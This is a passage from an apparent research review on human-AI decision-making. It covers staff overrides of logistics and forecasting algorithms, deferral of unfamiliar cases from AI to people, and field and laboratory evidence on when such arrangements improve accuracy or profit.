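At least one of the two sets must therefore have wrong labels for 14.5 per cent or more of the buildings. A model that matched that set perfectly would repeat all of those errors and still get a perfect score. Small improvements in a model's score are also hard to interpret when the labels are this uncertain.

Human review is less useful when the damage isn't visible in the image. If floodwater has ruined the inside of a house but left its roof intact, a person looking at the image will probably approve the AI's grade of "no damage". Like the police officer comparing two photographs of a face, the reviewer has the same evidence as the software and is likely to make the same mistake. A resident or an inspector at the door would have information that the software lacks and could correct the grade.

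Errors in damage assessment can have serious consequences even without AI. Manzini and colleagues cite a 2024 National Academies report on the aftermath of Hurricane Laura in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials used drone images instead of ground inspections. People mislabelled the damage in those images, and as a result houses that could have been repaired were demolished. The agencies involved decided against virtual inspections in future. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the drone system's developers are now comparing drone data from Hurricane Ian with ground assessments by the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

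## Logistics: whether overriding the plan improves it

Companies use AI to plan delivery routes, pack orders and decide how much stock each shop should hold. They usually let staff override the result, because staff may know something the system doesn't. Logistics is a good field for testing whether overrides help, because a company makes thousands of similar decisions. It can let the system decide a random sample of them alone, then compare packing times or profits with the rest. However, staff also override plans for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which the usual measures can miss.

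### Several years with a planning system

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The freight company DB Schenker gave the researchers access. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, dispatchers sorted domestic delivery orders, the system planned the routes, and the dispatchers then adjusted them. The system was a tool in that dispatchers could change its output, but the summary describes them as treating it like a colleague who needed training.

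The experts could identify the system's faults but came to trust it anyway. This may not be over-reliance, because someone who knows which routes a system plans badly can check those and accept the rest.

Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted this trust because they made the system harder to understand and control. Suppose a dispatcher has learned that the system allows too little time for unloading at a hospital, and always adds 20 minutes. If an update fixes the fault and nobody tells the dispatcher, he or she will keep adding 20 minutes that are no longer needed. Plans can therefore get worse for a while after an improvement, unless the company explains what has changed.

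But growing trust is not always a good sign. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that includes the interviews, also describes several laboratory experiments. In one, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks. Across the studies, people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they grew familiar with it, sometimes more than they should have. Their trust and behaviour also developed differently. The interviews therefore can't show whether the dispatchers got better at spotting bad routes. Showing that would require a record of the routes they changed and an estimate of how the original routes would have turned out.

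Long experience with a system may also keep people from overreacting to one bad event. In *Trust under Pressure*, Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025) studied an AI dispatch system for food-delivery drivers. Adopting it reduced accident rates by 60 per cent, and the effect was stronger among less experienced drivers. But drivers who had an accident while using the system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they had already used it a lot. A single accident is weak evidence against a system that makes accidents much rarer, so some of these drivers may have given up protection.

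### Wrong for the plan, right for the company

The experts in the DB Schenker study also overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. OwnYourAI's summary describes dispatchers who chose less efficient routes to keep drivers happy, prevent conflicts and avoid losing valued staff.

Rejecting correct advice counts as under-reliance, but whether the advice is correct depends on the goal. Suppose the system keeps giving one driver the route with the heaviest unloading because that driver lives nearest to it. The dispatcher shares the route among several drivers, which costs an extra $15 a day, or $3,750 over 250 working days. If replacing a driver costs $10,000, the override saves money when:

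(reduction in the chance that the driver leaves) × 10,000 > 3,750

The override therefore saves money if it lowers the driver's chance of leaving that year by more than 37.5 percentage points. With a smaller effect it loses money, but the company might still want it if managers think nobody should have to drive the hardest route every day. A score based on distance or fuel would always count the override as a mistake. The Milwaukee officers who kept patrol cars close together for safety would have looked wrong for the same reason.

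Changing the target can be difficult, because a company may not notice what the target leaves out. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* gives an example from fast fashion. A firm that responds quickly to trends may have fewer unsold clothes in its shops but waste more fabric and half-finished stock earlier in production. If the firm measured only unsold clothes, it would think it had reduced waste.

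Even a well-meant override can be unfair, though, as when a dispatcher protects friends and gives the hard routes to everyone else. If dispatchers keep overriding the plan for the same reason, the company could build that reason into the plan, for example by limiting how often anyone gets the heaviest route. The system could then look for the cheapest plan within that limit, and drivers would not depend on one dispatcher's sympathy. Dispatchers would still need to handle unexpected problems, such as a driver whose child fell ill that morning.

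INFORMS's *The Symbiotic Relationship of Humans and AI* (2025) describes a warehouse experiment by De Lombaert and colleagues in which some workers could choose their order-picking tasks and others could not. Having a choice improved workers' satisfaction and motivation without reducing productivity.

Automated plans can also depend on human work that nobody records as an override. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai Motor Group. An automated system makes the dispatch decisions, and drivers deal with passengers who expected something different. For example, a driver might have to calm a passenger annoyed by a detour to collect someone else. A company that looked only at the plan would credit the system with some of the driver's work.

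### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Overrides can also show that a plan is hard to carry out. At the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm sets which items workers pack, in what order and in which box, to use as much of each box as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which increased packing time.

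Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the algorithm's packing instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. For example, the worker may see that a coat will fold into a smaller space. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because the items fit the box in only one awkward arrangement.

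The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one.

| Result for the targeted packages | Original algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | Baseline | 4.5% lower |

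Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. Workers in both groups could override the instructions, so the experiment compares two versions of a tool and can't show augmentation or synergy. But it shows that a company can sometimes reduce overrides by improving the plan instead of requiring workers to follow it.

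Like a teammate, the new algorithm adapts to how people behave, but it doesn't respond to the worker's view of the package in hand. Because it learns from past behaviour, it could also reproduce bad habits. If workers chose larger boxes simply because they were closer, the algorithm might start recommending those boxes. Faster packing suggests that this was not the main effect, but packing time doesn't account for the extra room that larger boxes take up in a van.

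### Two experiments with spare parts

The clearest evidence on whether overrides make money comes from retailers of vehicle parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a company whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. Its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could override a recommendation and keep the product.

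The experiment covered 4,397 products and 2,815 stores. For each product, about 15 per cent of the stores, chosen at random, followed the software, while the rest followed the merchant's decision. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They increased it for products in the growth stage, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining products. One likely reason is that an established product has a long sales record for the software to use, while a merchant may hear about demand for a new part before it appears in the data.

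A later experiment found that human changes raised profits by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with automation alone. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, across 17,476 products. Nobody measured how well the merchants would have done without the algorithm, so the result does not quite show synergy, which requires the combination to beat both the merchants alone and the algorithm alone.

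The two experiments may have had different results because the merchants contributed at different points. In the first, merchants replaced the software's decision, while in the second they gave their view of future demand and the algorithm used it to make the decision. Cao and colleagues' combined model used stock analysts' forecasts in a similar way. This is only a possible explanation, since neither experiment compared the two arrangements and they involved different kinds of decisions.

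In the second experiment, too, merchants' changes helped most with growth products, but these made up only 521 of the 17,476 products, so they can't account for all of the average gain. Merchants also did better with products that had earned high profits the year before and with products from large suppliers.

The results for large suppliers show why companies should measure profit as well as accuracy. Merchants' changes raised profit more for large suppliers' products than for small suppliers' products, but Kesavan and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the changes improved forecast accuracy. Being wrong by ten units costs more for some products than for others, so a company that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy could discourage changes that made money.

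### When adjustments add noise

A merchant can have useful private information and still make forecasts worse. Kesavan and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the merchant's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely it is spread, is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η)

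The covariance, Cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. But adjustments also vary for reasons unrelated to demand, and Var(η) adds to the spread. If the adjustments average out to about zero, they make forecasts more accurate only when:

Cov(ε, η) < −½Var(η)

Some illustrative numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units, the merchant's adjustments have a standard deviation of 6, and the correlation between them is −0.2. The merchant does know something, because the adjustments tend to go in the right direction. But the variance rises from 100 to 112:

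100 + 36 − 2 × 0.2 × 10 × 6 = 112

If the merchant made every adjustment half as large, the variance would fall to 97:

100 + 9 − 2 × 0.2 × 10 × 3 = 97

The same information now helps, so a merchant with weak evidence should make small changes. In the second spare-parts experiment, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the forecasts, but their knowledge of demand removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

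Many forecasters do less well. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or unhelpful cues.

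Planners' upward adjustments may be poor because planners fear empty shelves more than surplus stock. A planner who raises a forecast for this reason makes it less accurate but may be serving the company's interests. The company could avoid this conflict by asking for an honest forecast and adding spare stock separately. Fildes and colleagues also improved the adjusted forecasts with a procedure to remove bias, similar to the way Cao and colleagues corrected stock analysts' predictable errors.

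People also change the timing of orders. In the field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. A manager may have a good reason to delay a particular order, such as a full storeroom, but constant delay looks more like habit than a response to information the system lacks.

### Errors labelled as AI

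Planners may also react to what kind of system they think they are using. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional forecasting model to an AI-based one.

Managers generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the system was labelled as AI, even when it performed exactly as well as a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues think this is because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails. The experiments are better evidence of the label's effect than the retailer's data are, because the retailer changed the forecasting system itself as well as what managers thought they were using.

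A larger adjustment based on the same information adds more noise, so this reaction could make forecasts worse. Brau warns that introducing AI could disrupt a planning process that had worked reasonably well, raising stock costs and leaving shelves emptier. However, managers made smaller adjustments as the algorithms improved, so they noticed when a system deserved more trust. New users may therefore overreact to an AI's mistakes, while long-standing users may become too tolerant of them.

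### What a useful override looks like

McKinley's co-authors advise planners to change a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike, bad weather or a competitor's supply problems, and not just because a number looks low. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, an older survey of 149 forecasters, likewise recommends limiting adjustments and asking managers to justify them in writing.

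Local knowledge can also improve routine decisions. Hosseini Dolatabad describes store managers who adjust automated staff schedules because they know which employees work well together or when a shop gets unusually busy, and reports that these changes often improve performance. A packer who can see that a box is damaged has the same kind of advantage. People can also help with new products, because the system has few past sales to learn from. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* found that setting prices with a model of salespeople's own pricing raised profits in most cases because the model was consistent, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

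However, the difficulty of a case does not by itself justify an override. *Between compliance and complexity* examined how dispatchers use an automatic system to assign ambulances to medical emergencies. They used the system less when events were more complex, although companies introduce such systems largely to help with complexity. A dispatcher may use it less because they know that a road is blocked, or because they trust it less when the stakes seem higher. Usage rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and wrongly following or overriding the system could be fatal.

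### Allowing overrides for some products

If overrides help with some products and harm others, a company can allow them only where they help. In an illustrative example, a chain sells 100 new products and 900 established ones. With automation, the average profit is $200 on a new product and $100 on an established one. Merchants' overrides raise the average to $260 on new products but lower it to $96 on established ones.

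| Who decides | New products | Established products | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides everything | $20,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Merchants may override everything | $26,000 | $86,400 | $112,400 |
| Merchants may override new products only | $26,000 | $90,000 | $116,000 |

The merchants lose $3,600 of their $6,000 gain through small mistakes on many ordinary products. A manager who compared only the first two rows would miss this loss, conclude that overrides work, and keep allowing them everywhere.

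Suppose overrides cost $10 on each established product instead of $4. Full discretion would then earn $107,000, less than full automation, but the best policy would still be to allow overrides on new products only. Two companies could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about whether overrides help on average, even though the same rule would be best for both.

In the 2025 spare-parts experiment, Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their gross margin in the previous year (units sold times profit per unit) and split them into ten equal groups. They estimated how much the company would gain over full automation if merchants could override forecasts only in certain groups.

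| Where merchants may change forecasts | Gain, as a share of the gain from allowing changes everywhere |
|---|---|
| The highest-margin tenth of products | 66% |
| The three highest-margin tenths | 107% |
| The six tenths with the best results from overrides | 110% |
| All products | 100% |

Limiting changes to the three highest-margin groups would therefore earn slightly more than allowing them everywhere, and merchants would have 70 per cent fewer products to review. But among established products, they changed forecasts for 82 per cent of those with high margins and 79 per cent of those with low margins, although their changes increased profit only for the high-margin ones. Merchants may have thought harder about high-margin products because more money was at stake.

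The extra gain from choosing the best groups is modest and probably overstated. Kesavan and colleagues identified the groups from the same results they used to estimate the gain, so some groups may have looked good by luck. A company could check this by choosing the groups from one year's results and measuring the gain in the next year's.

A retailer would also need to keep testing, because growing products mature and systems improve. INFORMS describes research by Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg in which people and AI depend on each other for learning, so automating a decision to save money now can make later decisions worse. Merchants who never review ordinary products may get worse at judging them, much as clinicians may lose diagnostic skills. The retailer could have merchants keep reviewing a small random sample of the automated products, which would give them practice and show whether their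 changes had started to help.

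## Unfamiliar cases: automation, deferral and joint examination

Merchants in the spare-parts experiments did best with growing products, for which the software had few past sales to learn from. This suggests letting an AI decide ordinary cases and asking people to help with unfamiliar ones. Samu and colleagues go further, reporting that having a person and the AI examine a case together "consistently outperforms full automation and simple deferral", especially when the AI has never seen that kind of case. Their evidence comes from A²C, a framework whose designers tested it with simulated people. Experiments with real people give mixed support to deferral, in which the AI passes some cases to a person, and very little support to joint examination.

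### Ambiguous, unfamiliar and confidently wrong

In an *ambiguous* case, the available information fits more than one answer. The baker's file, for example, looks the same as the files of applicants who repaid and of applicants who defaulted. Passing the case to an officer helps only if the officer can find out more, such as by asking about the hospital contract.

An *unfamiliar* case is one of a kind missing from the AI's training data. Suppose the bank trained its model on shops and restaurants, and the next applicant rents out kitchens by the hour. The model will still produce an estimate, but nothing in its past data shows whether the estimate is accurate. Which cases are unfamiliar depends on the system, and a case that is rare for people may not be rare for an AI. In Microsoft's study, most of the physicians failed to solve the journal cases, but the AI solved more than four-fifths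 of them.

A model is *confidently wrong* when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, it might put the kitchen company's risk at 2 per cent because the accounts look like a landlord's. If the bank's staff review only the applications where the model has low confidence, they won't see this one.

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) show an image-recognition system that labelled a photograph of an ibex as a parachute because the clouds and blue sky resembled its training photographs of parachutes. A standard classifier in the same study correctly labelled 76 per cent of ordinary photographs but only 24 per cent of black-and-white sketches of the same kinds of object.

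### How A²C works

Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A2C*, designed their framework for security centres that watch computer networks for attacks. It has four steps:

1. A detector scores how closely each case resembles the AI's training data.
2. If the score is high enough, the AI classifies the case and nobody reviews the result.
3. If the score is too low, a person examines the case. They see why the detector rejected it, what the AI would have answered and any other relevant information, such as reports on recent threats.
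4. If the person still can't settle the case, they work on it with a second AI system. Either side can suggest further analysis, and they exchange findings until the person decides.

The last step is meant to fill a gap in plain deferral, which assumes that the person can handle whatever the AI can't.

Tariq and colleagues tested the framework on four standard datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs and records of network attacks. They created unfamiliar cases by leaving some categories out of the AI's training. With the photographs, for example, the AI learned to recognise aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships. The most capable simulated expert also knew cars, cats and dogs, but neither knew horses or trucks. With the network data, the AI learned five kinds of attack, the expert knew ten more, and another seven were unknown to both.

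The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the best AI classifier and the most capable simulated expert.

| Dataset | AI alone, known kinds only | AI alone, all kinds | With deferral | Joint examination assumed to solve half of its cases | Joint examination assumed to solve all of its cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.5% | 49.0% | 77.4% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Clothing | 87.9% | 43.9% | 70.8% | 79.0% | 87.2% |
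| Photographs | 74.8% | 37.4% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| Network attacks | 99.5% | 33.4% | 35.2% | 65.7% | 96.2% |

The first two columns of scores show a weakness of automation. A classifier that has learned only even digits must call a 7 an even digit. About half of the test images were of unknown kinds, so the AI's scores on images fell by about half. Its scores on network attacks fell further because about two-thirds of the attacks were of unknown kinds.

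The deferral scores depend on what Tariq and colleagues assumed the expert knew. When the expert knew only the same kinds of network attack as the AI, deferral added about one point or less. When the expert knew only the ten extra kinds, deferral scored 32.8 per cent, slightly below full automation, probably because the detector sent the expert some attacks that were familiar to the AI but not to the expert.

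The joint-examination scores contain no examination at all. Tariq and colleagues simply assumed that the person and the AI would solve 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the cases that neither could settle alone. With D for the deferral score, *r* for the assumed success rate and K for the most that these cases could add, the results follow a straight line:

T = D + *r*K

For the photographs, D is 64.75 and K is 16.49, so a success rate of one half gives about 73.0. Joint examination could never do worse than deferral in this simulation, because *r* can't be negative. The "consistent" advantage that Samu and colleagues report was therefore built into the simulation. Real discussions can do harm, for example when an AI talks someone out of a correct answer. Samu and colleagues acknowledge that such frameworks rely heavily on simulations.

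### Two copies of GPT-4

A second A²C experiment did include discussions, but GPT-4 played both parts. One copy acted as a security analyst with little, moderate or long experience. The other, called SentinelBot, acted as the AI partner and could run data analysis. They discussed one example of each of the seven network attacks that were meant to be unfamiliar to both. A correct answer scored 1, a call for caution scored 0.5 and a wrong answer scored 0.

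The success rate was 29 to 43 per cent when the analyst had background information only on the AI's five kinds of attack. With information on the expert's ten kinds as well, it rose to 85.7 per cent for the two more experienced analysts. That figure represents five correct answers and two calls for caution:

(5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.857

All seven examples were attacks, so a system that raised the alarm every time would have scored 100 per cent, and one that always urged caution would have scored 50 per cent. The experiment also has no score for SentinelBot alone on these seven attacks, so it can't show that discussion helped. GPT-4 may already have known about them, since the dataset dates from 1999 and researchers use it widely.

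The experiments show that the four steps can fit together, which was their stated purpose. They provide no evidence about how well people work with an AI on unfamiliar cases. Tariq and colleagues planned to repeat the work with human experts.

### A test with 58 participants

Members of the same research group later ran such a study, although it did not test the whole framework. For *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues recruited 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify attacks in network records, and a few did both. The second group studied or researched cybersecurity, but none were professional analysts. Everyone judged some examples alone and others while questioning a language model.

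| Task | AI alone (F1) | People alone (F1) | Together (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network attacks | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

These scores show synergy, but each person judged only three emails alone and three with help, or two network records alone and two with help. The AI's own scores are exactly what a single pass over the six emails and four records would give. One fewer false alarm on the emails would have raised its F1 to 0.86, above the joint score, and catching one more attack would have raised its F1 on the network records to 1.

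Practice could also explain some of the gain on network attacks, because everyone did the unaided examples first. The researchers varied the order for the emails, where the gain was smaller.

Joint examination still succeeded in some conversations and failed in others. Across both tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases and abandoned a right answer after bad advice in eight. In 14 more cases, they kept a wrong answer despite good advice. On the phishing task, people were more likely to follow the AI when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right.

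The participants discussed every example in the assisted part of the study, including ones they could have settled alone. A²C uses discussion only for cases that neither the AI nor the human could settle alone, and the AI's advice may be much worse on those cases.

### Deferral rules and prediction sets

The simplest deferral rule passes on a case when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues described in 2018, also takes account of how well the person is likely to do. The system passes on a case when:

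(chance that the person is right) − (cost of the person's time) > (chance that the AI is right)

A model with only 60 per cent confidence in its answer should therefore keep a case if the person would be right 55 per cent of the time. To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases that show where people succeed and fail, and it has none for a new kind of case. The rule can also go out of date, since people's accuracy may change once they see only the difficult cases.

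A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers. Researchers use past cases to decide how long the list must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent of the time. If the list for a loan contains only "will repay", the bank might let the model decide. If it contains both "will repay" and "will default", the application goes to an officer. The 95 per cent is an average over cases like the past ones, so it is not guaranteed for new kinds of cases. For example, a classifier that has learned only even digits cannot include 7 in its list.

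Deferral is also limited because the final answer always comes from either the person or the AI. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that no such arrangement can beat a perfect selector, which picks the better answer in every case. Beating this selector is a stricter standard than synergy.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a compromise between the two estimates can't beat the perfect selector either. If an officer puts the baker's risk of default at 20 per cent and the model puts it at 40, the average of 30 will be less accurate than the model's estimate if the baker defaults, and less accurate than the officer's if the baker repays. A compromise can do better when the estimates are of quantities. If the officer and the model forecast sales of 20 and 30 cakes and the baker sells 25, the average is exactly right. Loans and diagnoses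 have yes-or-no outcomes, so joint examination could beat perfect deferral there only by turning up something new, such as the contract.

### When deferral pays

An invented example shows what deferral needs in practice. Of 1,000 cases, 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. The AI is right in 95 per cent of the familiar cases and 50 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. A person is right in 85 per cent of the familiar cases and 80 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

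| Who decides | Unfamiliar cases for the person | Familiar cases for the person | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 0 | 0 | 905 |
| The person decides everything | 100 | 900 | 845 |
| A detector with few false alarms | 70 | 90 | 917 |
| A detector with many false alarms | 70 | 300 | 896 |
| A perfect detector | 100 | 0 | 935 |

Each unfamiliar case that goes to the person adds 0.3 right answers on average, and each familiar one loses 0.1. If the detector passes on *u* unfamiliar and *f* familiar cases, the total is:

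T = 905 + 0.3*u* − 0.1*f*

With 70 unfamiliar cases, the gain disappears once the detector also passes on 210 familiar ones. This assumes that these false alarms are typical familiar cases. If they are harder than usual for the AI, they will reduce the gain less, and some may be worth passing on.

The person's advantage on unfamiliar cases matters just as much. If the person were right in 60 per cent of them instead of 80, the total correct with the better detector would be 903, two fewer than with the AI alone. With that detector, the person has to be right in at least 63 per cent of the unfamiliar cases for deferral to do better than the AI alone.

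The person gets 56 of the 70 unfamiliar cases right, so joint examination could add at most 14 more correct answers. But the person would have to recognise which 14 cases needed more work, and the discussion would have to leave the 56 correct answers unchanged.

### Deferral with real people

The clearest success comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and online workers judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system searched the web to check each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how many runs agreed.

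The workers' majority answer replaced the AI's for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. The workers were correct on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, although the AI was better overall.

| Arrangement | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Workers alone, majority answer | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Deferral, workers unaided | 89.3% |
| Deferral, workers shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

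Both forms of deferral achieved synergy with real people. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold after seeing which values worked best. This may exaggerate the gain a little, but deferral also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds. The developers had trained the AI for this task, so the sentences were familiar to it even when it was uncertain about them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well deferral would work on a new kind of case.

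The last row is also the best evidence that an AI can help with cases it can't settle itself. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Only showing workers the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved their accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers who saw this material were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent without it. When the verdict was wrong, the material didn't reduce their accuracy. Workers who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdict did worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong.

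The AI's role resembled that of a colleague who fetches the documents and leaves another to decide. It didn't respond to the workers, so this was not a discussion. A bank could do the same with the kitchen company by having the system gather accounts from similar businesses without showing its estimate.

The gain in image recognition was smaller and less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues had an AI label the photographs it was most confident about, while online participants judged whether its labels for the rest were right. Average accuracy across four versions of the AI rose from 85.8 to 87.9 per cent for everyday objects but stayed at 86.8 per cent for bird species. In tests where half of the AI's labels were wrong, participants judged 76 to 82 per cent of the object labels correctly, but only 65 to 70 per cent of the bird labels. Deferral seems to have helped only where participants knew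 the subject. These experiments used ordinary photographs, so they did not test the human-AI team on the sketches on which the AI did so badly.

### Finding the cases to pass on

The evidence on detectors is less encouraging. In the A²C simulations, the best detectors correctly separated known from unknown kinds of case 93 to 96 per cent of the time, and the weakest only 75 to 80 per cent. Tariq and colleagues picked the best of several methods for each dataset after testing them on the unknown kinds. A bank can't do that, because it doesn't know what the next unfamiliar business will look like.

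Even a very accurate detector can reduce the number of right answers when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the person and the AI are as accurate as before. A detector that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will also send the person 495 familiar cases. The person will get 28.5 more of the unfamiliar cases right than the AI would, but 49.5 fewer of the familiar ones. A²C's tests could not have shown this problem because at least half of their cases were unfamiliar.

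Many systems use the AI's own confidence instead of a separate detector. Shi and colleagues measured how well this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in tasks related to AI safety, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Agreement among the human judges, which can serve as a measure of their confidence, scored 0.64. The weakness of both the AI and human signals probably helps explain why none of the methods reliably picked the better answer.

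Correcting an AI's overconfidence doesn't solve this. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to pass on. Shi and colleagues made the models' stated confidence more realistic on average, but this did not necessarily make it better at identifying errors.

Deferral by confidence also leaves a model's high-confidence errors unchecked. In the example with 1,000 cases, the better detector leaves 840 with the AI, which will get about 55 of them wrong. The bank could ask officers to judge a random sample of the 840. A sample of 42 would turn up only two or three errors, too few to improve the total much, but over several months the bank would learn how often its model is wrong when its confidence is high. The Swedish mammography trial had less of this problem, because a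 radiologist read even the scans with the lowest risk scores.

### Time for the difficult cases

Deferral gives people fewer cases, but harder ones. Workers in Jain and colleagues' study made about 15 judgements an hour when they had the AI's evidence, so the 280 uncertain sentences, at five judgements each, would take about 95 hours. About 70 more sentences would get the right verdict than with the AI alone. That improvement may be worth the money for diagnosing cancer but not for checking film trivia.

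Unfamiliar cases can also arrive all at once. After a hurricane, the AI may be unreliable on thousands of buildings in images from a new region, just when inspectors are busiest. People who have to hurry may follow the AI's suggestion instead of examining the case, as Swaroop and colleagues found in their experiment with timers. An organisation that staffs for an average week may then be deferring cases to people who don't have time to examine them.

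### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The calculations so far assume that someone knows how accurate the AI and the person are on unfamiliar cases, but nobody knows this for a new kind of case. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) look for a way to use the AI that is guaranteed to do at least as well as ignoring it, however good or bad the AI turns out to be within a plausible range. In their model, the person knows how good their own forecasts are and how often the AI agrees with them, but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth.

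Two conditions are enough. The AI's forecasts must contain at least some information about the truth, and its errors must not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do go in the same direction, the AI can still help when:

γ < δ(1 − R²)

Here γ is the most that the two sets of errors might vary together, and δ is the least that the AI's forecasts might vary with the truth. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own forecasts explain. If those forecasts explain 80 per cent of it, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. If they explain only 20 per cent, γ can be up to four-fifths of δ. The better a person forecasts, the more the AI's errors must differ from theirs for the person to use it safely.

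Without this uncertainty, the person could benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts. The guarantee also covers only augmentation, not synergy.

They checked the conditions on two sets of real forecasts, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as the AI. One set had 7,383 human forecasts of events and economic data, and the other had forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 in the first set and 0.22 in the second, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Adding the AI to the human forecasts brought essentially no improvement in the first set, but it reduced the average squared error by about 3 per cent in the second.

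Byun and Wilder then changed the AI's instructions to try to make its errors differ more from people's. Only one attempt in 12 produced errors that tended to go in the opposite direction. In that attempt, they told the AI to argue against the obvious view when forecasting the experiments. Its own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts now reduced the average squared error by about 6 per cent. A bank that chose its model only for accuracy might miss one that was more useful to its officers.

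### Whether people keep their advantage

Deferral becomes harder to justify as AI improves on unfamiliar cases. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the AI's accuracy on the unfamiliar ones rises from 50 to 75 per cent, while the person's stays at 80. The AI alone would get 930 cases right. Using the better detector, which passes 70 unfamiliar and 90 familiar cases to the person, would lower the total to 924.5. Once the AI reaches 80 per cent on the unfamiliar cases, even a perfect detector adds nothing.

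Some evidence suggests that people's advantage over AI is getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than 40 sets of test questions, looking for tasks on which people might still correct an AI, and kept eight. They often rejected a set because AI already did almost perfectly on it. In the sets they kept, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on about one item in eight. The figure would probably be lower in everyday work, because they chose tasks that were difficult for AI.

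AI help can also erode the advantage. Shi and colleagues showed people the AI's three best answers. When the AI's first choice was wrong but one of the other two was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time in a lie-detection task and 16 per cent of the time in a task about emotional conversations.

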